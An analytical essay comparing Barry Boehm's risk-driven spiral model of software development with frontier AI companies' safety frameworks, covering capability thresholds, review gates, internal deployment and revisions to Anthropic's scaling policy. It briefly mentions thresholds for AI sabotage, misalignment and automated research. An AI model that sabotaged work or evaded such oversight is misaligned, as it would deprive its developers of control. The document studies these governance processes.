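# Risk-driven iterative development as a model for frontier AI safety processes

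## Background: software life cycles and AI safety frameworks

Risk-driven iterative development means running a technical project in repeated cycles, with the team deciding what to do next and how much effort to spend based on the size of the remaining risks. The software engineer Barry Boehm developed its best-known form, the spiral model, in the 1980s while working at the defense contractor TRW. Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, now follow a process that looks similar. They build a model, test it for dangerous abilities, decide whether to go on, and start again with a stronger one. They set out the rules for those decisions in published policies called safety frameworks.

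Software engineers have about four decades of experience with risk-driven iteration, including on large military and aerospace systems, where failure has severe consequences. Does that record support using the method as a template for AI? The answer also matters for staged capability development, in which developers make AI systems more capable in limited steps and conduct a review before each new step.

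### Life-cycle models and how they failed

A life-cycle model sets the order of the stages of work on a system, from first idea to retirement, and the criteria for moving from one stage to the next. In *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988), Boehm, who preferred the term "process model", reduced these to two questions: what to do next, and how long to keep doing it. The model does not cover how to carry out a stage, such as how to lay out the data or draw up a design. Boehm cared about order because, in his account, many projects had failed by pursuing their stages in the wrong order.

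The earliest programmers used a two-step model called code-and-fix, in which they wrote some code and then fixed the problems in it. They thought about requirements, design and testing afterward. After enough repairs, the code became so tangled that further repairs were expensive, and engineers concluded that design had to come before coding. Even well-designed programs often met users' needs so poorly that users rejected them or paid to have them rebuilt, so requirements had to come before design. Fixing faults also cost more than it should have because nobody had prepared for testing or later changes.

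By 1956, work on SAGE, a large computer network for American air defense, had led to a "stagewise" model in which developers planned, specified, coded and repeatedly tested software in a set order. The waterfall model of 1970 added feedback between neighboring stages and a trial version built alongside the early analysis. The waterfall model became the basis of most government and industry standards for buying software.

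In the waterfall model, a team leaves the requirements stage when it has a complete document. Boehm thought this rule worked for compilers and secure operating systems but worked badly for interactive software, because users often cannot describe what they want until they see it. The team then writes a detailed specification of something nobody yet understands, and builds it.

*Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) gives an example from TRW, Boehm's former employer. In the early 1980s, TRW agreed to build an information system for more than a thousand users at a large government organization. Based on user surveys and an oversimplified performance analysis, the two sides wrote a response time of under one second into the contract. After 2,000 pages of requirements, the software architects found that only a custom design with more than 25 minicomputers could respond that quickly, and it would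 cost nearly $100 million. The parties then built a prototype and learned that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A modified client-server design could achieve this for $30 million. If they had built the prototype before signing, they would have had no reason to require a one-second response. Boehm chose this example to argue for spiral development, so it illustrates how the failure happens but isn't evidence of how often it does.

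Evolutionary development reverses the order. The team delivers a small working product, watches how people use it, and extends it in whatever direction that experience suggests. Boehm found it hard to tell apart from code-and-fix. It also depends on the running system staying flexible enough for changes that nobody planned, and he named three situations where it does not:

- Several applications grew up separately and must later work together.
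- Temporary workarounds have hardened into fixed constraints, as when a committee adopts a provisional set of equipment codes as the company standard.
- New software has to replace a badly structured old system piece by piece.

In each the team has accumulated code that is hard to change before giving any thought to the long-range structure.

A waterfall team can commit too early, and an evolutionary team can put off structural decisions too long. Boehm proposed choosing the process based on each project's risks. A team should build prototypes if it is mainly unsure what users want, or write specifications if it is mainly unsure whether the parts will fit together. In 2000 he listed six conditions under which waterfall remains the right choice. When all six hold, failing to write the full specification is itself a risk. The conditions include that developers can know the requirements in advance,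 that the requirements hide no unresolved high risks, and that they will not change much.

### How companies make and use a frontier model

Frontier AI developers do not meet the first of those conditions. They can state what they want from a model, but they cannot specify its abilities line by line, because they do not program them in. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the model's "weights", the strengths of the connections in a large artificial network, to improve its performance on a training task. This sometimes produces new abilities that nobody predicted.

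The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of AI development. Developers first collect and filter data. In pretraining, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which yields a "base model" with broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters and a chat interface. Once it is in use, they monitor and update it.

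These stages overlap in practice, and much of the process is already iterative before any safety policy is applied. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computation when they are used. The results of a safety test on one version can therefore become outdated even if no one trains a new base model.

AI companies deploy their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months, and Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code, and outsiders see little of how they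 are used. Companies also increasingly rely on these models for AI research (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026), so a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company has examined it.

This changes where reviews belong in the life cycle. A gate, meaning a review that can stop or delay the next step, comes late if it is used only before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes its safeguards in three phases: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. Two months earlier, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, addressed an earlier stage. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing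 any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### What a safety framework is

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one.

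Most of these policies set conditional rules. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must carry out a stated response, such as tighter security or a halt. In Boehm's terms, these are rules for moving from one stage to the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the cycle that should follow, in which the company reassesses the risk after adding safeguards and, if the risk is still unacceptable, adds more safeguards, halts deployment, or recalls the model.

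In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached one such threshold, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that level calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

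Not every framework has all the parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Those counts are a year old, and companies revise their policies often. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's list of published policies now shows version 3.4. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), new laws, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, increasingly require frameworks that had been voluntary.

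*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would decide. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median score. A written cycle of testing and review is therefore weak evidence of how a company will behave when a test goes badly.

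### Project risk and public harm

Boehm and the AI companies mean different things by risk. In 2000, Boehm defined risks as situations or events "that can cause a project to fail to meet its goals". A late delivery or a system too slow to use is a project risk in this sense. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, concerns severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This is a risk of public harm, because most of the people who would suffer the loss have no part in the project.

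Project risk and risk to society can be calculated the same way. Risk exposure is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, and a team can rank risks by that product no matter who would bear the loss. The result depends on whose losses the team counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, that one more round of testing would halve that chance, and that the delay would cost the company $2 million. The extra round would cut the expected damage from $10 million to $5 million, so it would be well worth the cost for society as a whole. But if the team counted only project risk, the round would have a cost and no benefit, and a team that followed the risk-driven method faithfully would skip it.

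Real cases are less stark than this because lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation push some of the public's loss back onto the company. But delay is also a project risk. In 1988, Boehm gave the example of a team leaving the spiral early because its product was so late that it had missed its market. More testing can reduce harm to the public while raising project risk. A team that addresses the largest risk first may then test more if it counts public harm, or less if it counts project risk.

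Nothing in Boehm's definition prevents a team from adding public safety to the project's goals, and his list of the risks that requirements can hide includes safety and security alongside cost and schedule. But the interested parties he lists in the same passage are users, customers, developers, maintainers and investors, not the wider public. The public's losses therefore count only if one of those parties has a reason to raise them. A customer for flight-control software has such a reason, because a crash would harm the customer too. In an AI company, the job of raising them falls to safety staff, or to a regulator if one has the power.

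A business system that came in on budget and pleased its users is good evidence that risk-driven iteration reduces project risk, but weak evidence that it reduces public harm. Projects where a malfunction could kill people are a closer match for frontier AI, because their project risks and public risks largely coincide. Not all such projects have moved to iteration. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that the waterfall model remains valuable where safety demands a more rigid process, and give aircraft software as their example.

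### The evidence available

The evidence comes in several forms, each with its own bias. Comparing the labs' documents with Boehm's model can show whether the rules match, but not whether the labs follow them. Experiments and simulations can isolate the effect of working in cycles, though they use small tasks or simplified assumptions. Case histories have the high stakes that experiments lack, but they favor successes, which people are more likely to write up. Audits of troubled programs overrepresent failures. The labs' observed conduct is the most direct evidence, but it covers only a few years. Past experience is a poor guide to failures that nobody can undo, so assessing them depends more on theoretical argument.

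Few sources directly compare risk-driven iterative development with frontier AI safety processes. Ee and colleagues come close. They discuss the waterfall model and its faster successors, and propose a six-phase life cycle for frontier AI, from planning to monitoring. But they aim to assign safety work to every phase and start it earlier, not to let the largest remaining risk determine what happens next. Other papers borrow from neighboring fields. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) connects current AI practice with established risk management. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies safety assurance, in which engineers argue from evidence that a system is safe enough, and calls for that argument to cover the system's whole life. Most conclusions about Boehm's method as a template for AI are therefore inferred from projects unrelated to AI.

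## How the spiral model works

Boehm drew his model as a line winding outward from a center. Distance from the center represents the money spent so far, and each full turn is one cycle of work. The team takes the same steps in every turn, whether it is defining a system's overall concept or coding one part of it.

### One cycle, step by step

In Boehm's 1988 description, a cycle starts with the team listing its objectives for the part of the product it is about to work on, such as speed or ease of later change. The team also lists alternative ways to get that part, such as two different designs, reused code or a finished product it could buy, and the constraints on each alternative, such as cost and schedule.

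The team then compares the alternatives against the objectives and constraints. This often reveals uncertainties, such as whether a planned network can carry the expected traffic. If an uncertainty poses a serious risk to the project, the team looks for a cost-effective way to resolve it. It can build a prototype, run a simulation, measure existing equipment, survey users, or ask other customers how a component has worked for them.

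The team then decides, based on the remaining risks, whether to build a more detailed prototype or to write requirements and designs much as a waterfall project would. Two projects that follow the spiral model can therefore look quite different, and Boehm later called the model a "process model generator".

Each cycle ends with a review by the main people and organizations concerned with the product. They examine everything the cycle produced, along with the plan and resources for the next cycle. The aim is for all of them to commit to that plan. The review of a single programmer's component may be an informal walk-through. A review of a whole system's requirements brings together the developer, customer, users and maintainers.

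Boehm treated the whole project as a test of the hypothesis that software could improve some operation. If the hypothesis fails at any point, perhaps because a better commercial product appears, the team ends the spiral. Otherwise, the spiral ends when the team installs the software, and using it is the final test of the hypothesis. This stopping rule concerns whether the project is still worthwhile for its sponsors, so a project that is profitable for them but dangerous to other people would pass.

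Osterweil (2011), in *A Process Programmer Looks at the Spiral Model*, rewrote the cycle in a formal language for describing processes. In his version, four phases lead to a review, and a failed review starts another cycle. He admired the model but found it too informal to offer more than suggestions for how to carry out the work. Boehm had conceded much of this in 1988, when he wrote that the nature and objectives of the reviews still needed to be defined in more detail.

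### The TRW Software Productivity System

Boehm's main example was a set of software tools that TRW built for its own programmers. The company began with a cheap feasibility study, which Boehm called Round 0, and increased its spending as it learned more.

| | Resources | Objective | Main risks | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 2 person-months | Raise productivity significantly at reasonable cost | No large gains available; improvements clash with company constraints | Fund a larger study |
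| Round 1 | 12 person-months | Double productivity in five years for $10,000 per person | Missing better options; cost and performance of network and workstations | Build a prototype; commit a project to using it |
| Round 2 | 15-person team funded for a year | Easy-to-use tools for all staff and all stages of work | Mismatch with users' needs; poor usability; Unix performance and support | Proceed with the development plans |

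In Round 0, five part-time staff spent two person-months interviewing developers and managers, studying unusually productive TRW projects and analyzing a cost model. They considered better offices, staffing and management alongside new tools, so the study could have ended with a decision to build no software. They ruled out otherwise attractive designs built around a single large computer shared by the whole company, because TRW had to keep projects with different security classifications apart.

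In Round 1, the team made the goals measurable. It visited other organizations and tested a prototype network that TRW was developing for another project. The team settled on private offices and personal terminals connected to shared minicomputers, and put off choosing an operating system. TRW then committed 15 people for a year, or 180 person-months, to a prototype. It also committed an upcoming 100-person project to using the prototype, and set up a steering group to keep the tools from becoming too specialized for that project.

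In Round 2, the team wrote the top-level requirements. Several depended on the choice of operating system, so the team ran a small extra spiral on that question and chose Unix for the central computers. Staff from the 100-person project helped write the requirements and shifted them toward tools for the early stages of a project, which their own project was about to enter.

The team deliberately made the later design documents uneven in detail. For one tool, it fully specified the "undo" function, because a mistake there would have been serious, and left most of the help messages for later. The team also returned to earlier steps when it had reason to. While designing a second tool, it found that it could reuse parts of the first, which exposed problems in the second tool's requirements. The team revised the requirements and avoided much recoding.

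By 1988 the system had more than 300 tools and 1.3 million instructions, 93 percent of them reused from other software. More than 25 projects had used at least part of it. Every project that used it fully had raised productivity by at least 50 percent, and most had doubled it. Boehm measured these gains against a cost model's predictions for traditional methods, without a comparison group. The gains came from using the tools, so they suggest that TRW built something useful, but they can't show whether another process would have produced it just as well.

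TRW underestimated the risk that projects would refuse to use Unix. Many projects whose products did not run on Unix would not develop them on a Unix system, sometimes because their customers would not allow it, so fewer projects adopted the tools than TRW had expected. The team had listed performance and support as risks and surveyed organizations that used Unix, but those organizations had already accepted it and were poorly placed to explain why others would refuse. TRW could apply this lesson to its next system.

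### How much testing is enough

Boehm wanted the size of the risks to determine how much effort each activity gets, and in 2000 he illustrated this with the example of testing a product before shipping it. His method is to add up the risk exposures, where each exposure is the probability of a loss multiplied by the size of that loss.

Longer testing reduces a company's exposure to losses from defects, because it finds more of them, but increases its exposure to the risk of competitors taking the market. The company should stop testing when the sum of the two exposures is lowest. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars.

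| Weeks of testing | Defect exposure | Delay exposure | Total | Total with defect loss × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 500.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | **3.5** | 201.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | **103.5** |

With the original figures, six weeks of testing is best. If each defect does 100 times as much damage, the longest test is clearly best. Boehm similarly noted that an internet startup should stop testing much earlier than the builder of a nuclear power plant.

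The calculation goes wrong when the company bears only part of the loss. Suppose the last column is the true total for everyone affected, but the company would pay only one hundredth of the damage from defects. It then uses the "Total" column and stops at six weeks, because four more weeks would save it $1 million in defect exposure but cost it $2 million in delay. The same four weeks would save everyone together $100 million. With these figures, six weeks is too short for society whenever the company bears less than half of the loss.

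Boehm warned that to draw these curves, a company must also accumulate "a fair amount of calibrated experience" on how losses change with testing time and delay. A maker of accounting software can get this from earlier releases, but an AI developer has little comparable experience of the rare, severe harms its safety framework covers, so it must estimate its defect exposure largely by judgment.

Tests can also be wrong. Boehm and Lane (2008), in *Using the Incremental Commitment Model (ICM) to Help Execute Competitive Prototyping (CP)*, calculated what a prototype is worth when its results are unreliable. In their example, a bold design has an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $20 million, while a conservative design gains $20 million for certain. Without more information, the team should choose the bold design, which is worth $40 million on average. A perfect test would raise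 the average to $60 million by letting the team choose the bold design only when it would work, so the team should pay at most $20 million for such a test.

Real prototypes sometimes pass a bad design or fail a good one. Boehm and Lane compared prototypes of several sizes and found that the best cost $5 million. It passed bad designs 20 percent of the time and failed good designs 10 percent of the time, but still left the team $7 million better off on average. A flawless $22 million prototype would have left the team $2 million worse off.

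If the bold design could lose $2 billion instead of $20 million, with everything else the same, a team that relied on the $5 million prototype's test result would now lose $146 million on average, not counting the cost of the prototype. To do better than the safe choice, the prototype would have to pass bad designs less than about 3.6 percent of the time. A test that is reliable enough for an ordinary commercial decision may therefore be far too unreliable to justify a step that could do great harm.

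### The six invariants and their look-alikes

By 2000 many organizations were using the word "spiral" for processes that had little to do with Boehm's. He blamed this partly on his own diagram, which had led people to think the spiral was just a series of small waterfalls, or that a team could never return to an earlier decision. Boehm set out six "invariants", features that every true spiral process has, and named the look-alikes that each one rules out.

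| Invariant | Spiral look-alike it rules out |
|---|---|
| Work out the concept, requirements, plans, design and key code together | A series of waterfalls on a project with major unresolved risks |
| In every cycle, consider objectives, constraints, alternatives and risks, then review and commit | Phases that leave out key interested parties |
| Let risk decide how much effort each activity gets | Step-by-step development that ignores risk; an impeccable plan with no commitment to managing the risks |
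| Let risk decide how detailed each document or product is | Complete specifications for parts that should stay flexible |
| Use three anchor point milestones to manage commitments | Evolutionary development with no long-term architecture |
| Attend to the whole system and its whole life | Design methods that ignore performance, cost and operation |

At TRW, requiring a one-second response time raised a system's estimated cost from $30 million to nearly $100 million. This shows what happens when a team fixes its requirements before working on the design. In *High Maturity Is Not A Procrustean Bed*, Boehm, Turner and colleagues (2014) add that the mistake delayed the project by 13 months, which they considered lucky.

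Boehm gives a smaller example of leaving people out, in which a team was building an image viewer for a university library. The team chose a fast commercial product that ran well only on Windows, although many of the library's users had Macintosh or Unix machines. Reviewers approved the choice at first because versions for those machines seemed to be coming soon. When the versions didn't come, the team switched at a later review to a slower product that ran on everything, after wasting a good deal of work. Boehm thought a representative of the Macintosh or Unix users would have caught the problem at the start. He also wanted reviewers to have the authority to make commitments that their organizations would honor, because otherwise those organizations might only appear to be participating.

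A specification can have too much detail or too little. One specification required a text editor to have a button for every operation, and the buttons left too little room for the text. But Boehm wanted precise specifications for the connection between hardware and safety-critical software, since a mismatch there could be dangerous.

Boehm's "impeccable spiral plan with no commitment to managing the risks identified" is the look-alike that matters most for judging safety frameworks. He gave it one line and no example. A team with such a plan identifies its risks, ranks them and writes a plan for each, but doesn't spend the money or accept the delay that the plans require. Its documents would look the same as those of a sincere project, so an observer would have to find out whether a known risk had ever changed the budget, the schedule or the design.

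### The anchor point milestones

The original spiral had no fixed points at which the parties committed themselves to a larger stage. Workshops of industry and government participants in the mid-1990s filled the gap with three reviews:

- **Life Cycle Objectives.** The parties confirm that at least one way of building the system is viable and commit to designing it. Boehm compared this to getting engaged.
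- **Life Cycle Architecture.** They choose one design and commit to the full project, which is the equivalent of getting married. On large systems, staff and spending rise sharply after this point.
- **Initial Operational Capability.** They commit to putting the system into use, after preparing the software, the site and the users. Boehm compared this to having a first child.

At the first two reviews, the parties examine a description of how people will use the system, the results from prototypes, the requirements, the architecture, the plan and a "feasibility rationale". The rationale must show that a system built to this design would meet the requirements, match the prototypes, and stay within the budget and schedule. If it doesn't, the team must rework the whole package.

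Boehm likened this way of funding a project to stud poker, in which a player pays a little to see the next card and can fold without losing much. In roulette, the player bets the whole stake up front. The comparison to poker works when the most that can be lost is what has already been bet, and a failed software project usually loses only the money already spent on it.

At the Life Cycle Architecture review, the parties can hold up a project that has no long-term design. The project doesn't need to have eliminated its major risks if it has an acceptable plan for managing them. Reviewers can reasonably accept such a plan for a late component. If the unresolved risk is severe harm to the public, it matters a lot who decides whether the plan is acceptable.

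Boehm's outline of the life-cycle plan lists the "general public" with users, customers and maintainers among the parties that a project may need to identify. He did not say who should represent the public at a review or whether that person could block the next stage.

### Limits that Boehm recognized

The method relies heavily on developers' ability to recognize risks. A good team examines the hard parts of a system in detail and leaves the easy parts for later. In 1988 Boehm warned that an inexperienced team, or one that had bid too low, might instead specify the well-understood parts in detail and leave the poorly understood parts vague. Unless experienced people reviewed the specification carefully, it would create an "illusion of progress" while the project headed for disaster.

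He didn't think uniform documents solved the problem. Less experienced reviewers can check some aspects of them, but the few experts have to search through a mass of routine detail for the critical issues. A confident reference to a poorly understood technology can hide a gap in either kind of document.

Boehm proposed a simple risk management plan that a team could use with any process. The team lists its ten biggest risks, plans how to resolve each one, and reviews the list every month. To help teams get started, he also published a list of ten typical risks, including staff shortages, unrealistic schedules, the wrong user interface and unnecessary features. All ten are risks to the project rather than risks of harm to outsiders.

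The spiral also suited a company's internal projects better than work under contract, because an internal team can postpone decisions and change direction, while a contract usually has to specify in advance what the supplier will deliver. In this respect, AI companies developing their own models resemble TRW building its own tools.

Boehm wrote that if a project's requirements are very stable and errors would seriously endanger the system's mission, the risks push the spiral toward precise specification and formal methods rather than toward building something and learning from it. Engineers using formal methods write a mathematical specification of what the system must do and prove that the program matches it. In *A Risk-Driven Process Decision Table to Guide System Development Rigor* (2009), Boehm, Lane and Koolmanojwong recommended formal methods for security software and safety-critical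 chips. They noted that, at the time, engineers had to repeat much of the proof after every change, and almost all fully verified systems had fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

The same paper recommends quick iteration for small projects where failure would cost only money that the owner can spare. Such a team can release an incomplete product and fix its flaws in the next version. The paper states that this "would not be acceptable" for very critical applications. This is a serious problem for applying the spiral to frontier AI, because errors may be harmful enough to call for formal methods, but developers don't have the stable, precise requirements that those methods need. Boehm's rules show which approach to avoid in this situation but provide no tested replacement.

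### The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model

Boehm and his colleagues later rebuilt the method as the Incremental Commitment Spiral Model, partly to clarify what "spiral development" meant in the US Defense Department's purchasing rules. Boehm, Lane, Koolmanojwong and Turner (2014) admit in *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model* that the original version was "too easy to misinterpret". In the foreword, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks highlights two improvements: formal risk assessments at the checkpoints, and an explicit instruction that the parties regularly consider abandoning the project.

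The new model divides a project into phases: exploration, valuation, foundations, development and operations. A commitment review comes before each phase, and Boehm and colleagues describe four possible outcomes of the review.

| Level of risk | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Skip the analysis that the next phase would have added |
| Acceptable | Proceed to the next phase |
| High but addressable | Go back and do more work |
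| Too high | Reduce or change the project's scope, or stop |

Reviewers base their decisions on evidence. The developer must use prototypes, models, experiments or records of past performance to show that the proposed system will work and that the team can build it within the budget. Independent experts then check this evidence. The evidence is a deliverable with its own place in the plan and budget, whereas in the older model the feasibility rationale was one item in a package.

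*Better Management of Development Risks* (Boehm and Lane, 2009) explains why this was necessary. Some official guidance already called for feasibility evidence, but contracts usually didn't require developers to deliver it, and what they produced was generally too weak to support a decision. Under the new rule, a gap in the evidence is itself a risk. A developer that hasn't tested something can't treat the lack of bad results as good news, and must tell the reviewers about the gap and present a funded plan for dealing with it.

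Boehm and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with short invented cases. In one, the people responsible for the safety of a proposed system find the developer's safety evidence inadequate. They send the project back to analyze how the system could fail before it can enter the next phase. In another, a better product reaches the market first, and the parties cancel the project.

The spiral model doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Boehm and colleagues observe that at the same level of risk, bolder parties tend to go ahead or even skip phases, while more cautious ones may extend the current phase or stop. Independent experts can establish what the evidence shows, but the parties to the project still decide whether to go ahead. If those parties would gain from going ahead and outsiders would suffer most of the harm, better evidence only partly corrects the bias in the testing example.

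Some evidence suggests that successful projects work this way. Boehm and colleagues looked at 20 software projects that expert panels had chosen as the best of their year between 2002 and 2005. Fourteen explicitly let risk drive development, and 15 committed resources in stages. But the panels chose only successes, and without the same count for failed projects, nobody can tell whether these practices helped the projects succeed.

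*The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model* also includes an example about remotely piloted aircraft, a composite of several real programs. Officials see a demonstration in which one person controls four aircraft, and they sign an $800 million contract to develop the system in 40 months. At the preliminary design review, the contractor has no workable answer to common problems such as network failures and lost aircraft. The customers can't declare the review a failure without losing face, so they declare it passed. Programmers then start writing software while the engineers are still designing the hardware. The contractor calls this "concurrent engineering", which the authors condemn as a misuse of the term because it leaves no time to produce evidence or reconcile the two efforts. The project costs $3 billion and takes 80 months, and each operator can control only one aircraft.

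In the staged version, the customer pays four competing teams a total of $25 million for early prototypes and learns that four aircraft per operator is unrealistic. It funds three teams in the next stage, then two, and finally one. After 42 months and $1 billion, it has a system with one aircraft per operator. Both sets of figures are hypothetical, so the $2 billion saving illustrates the argument and is not a measured result. The failed review is more useful for judging a safety process. The reviewers already knew about the unsolved problems but let the project continue because stopping it would have embarrassed them.

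## Comparing the documents: lab safety frameworks against the spiral model

In Boehm's later model, a commitment review works only if the developer brings evidence and the reviewers are free to stop the project. AI companies publish their safety frameworks, so readers can check them for both requirements. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks all cover thresholds and safeguards, but they differ considerably on what must happen when a model crosses a threshold.

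### What each framework requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the fifth version that year. It relies mainly on the Risk Report, in which the company describes what its models can do and what safeguards it has, and assesses whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research.

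The policy sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive work, and the automation of research. The research threshold has the most detailed definition. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain.

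Staff experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. They need explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop development or deployment. For each threshold, the policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and a more ambitious standard that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to meet alone.

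Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it placed Astra at the Critical level. The company tests models during development and before deployment for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

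If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, this framework does require OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule lets the company resume once it has written the standard, although another rule then requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. A critical reading of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. When Astra came close to a Critical threshold in August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the work on it and continued the rest under its strictest controls.

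OpenAI also defines severe harm differently in different documents. The *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's separate governance framework, written for legal purposes, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "Critical Capability Levels". The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each level at the smallest set of abilities the model would need. METR's December 2025 comparison used version 3.0, which has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). This version also covers harmful manipulation, which the main policies of the other two companies do not. METR lists the framework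 among the policies with a testing schedule, oversight measures, and conditions for halting both deployment and development. One of its weapons levels refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI, which is close to Boehm's risk exposure. The other two companies' thresholds describe what a model can do and leave the probability of harm to be judged later.

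### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

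The first version also came very close to staged capability development. Anthropic's tests were supposed to show that a model was at least a sixfold scale-up short of a dangerous threshold. With that margin, testing again after every fourfold increase should give the company warning before it reaches the threshold. This depends on predicting what a larger model will be able to do, which Anthropic found it couldn't do with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. It still required a test after each fourfold increase in effective computation, but allowed six months instead of three between tests of models that had improved in other ways. It explained that quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

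In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its third-level security had to withstand, arguing that the danger at that level came mainly from many users getting around the safeguards. By February 2026 it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

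Two weeks later, the company rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as based on more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that would match everyone in its public bug-bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early, by the company's own assessment.

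The rewrite also removed the link between reviews and the size of the step, so Version 3.4 requires no test after a given increase in computation. In Anthropic's illustrative figures, effective scale normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate it triples in the six months that can pass between Risk Reports, which is well within the old sixfold buffer. At the doubled rate it grows ninefold in six months and exceeds the buffer. A separate analysis may come sooner, but only after the company judges that a model is significantly more capable or dangerous. The doubled rate is no longer a remote possibility. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

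Anthropic appears to have noticed the gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy on the pace of development, because rules about deploying dangerous models may not be enough alone.

### Did the rewrite weaken the commitment?

The case that it did rests mainly on an appendix to version 3.4, where Anthropic sets out when it promises to delay. It will delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. That promise lasts until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their safety, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost,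 Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In 2023 it had promised to pause regardless of what other companies did.

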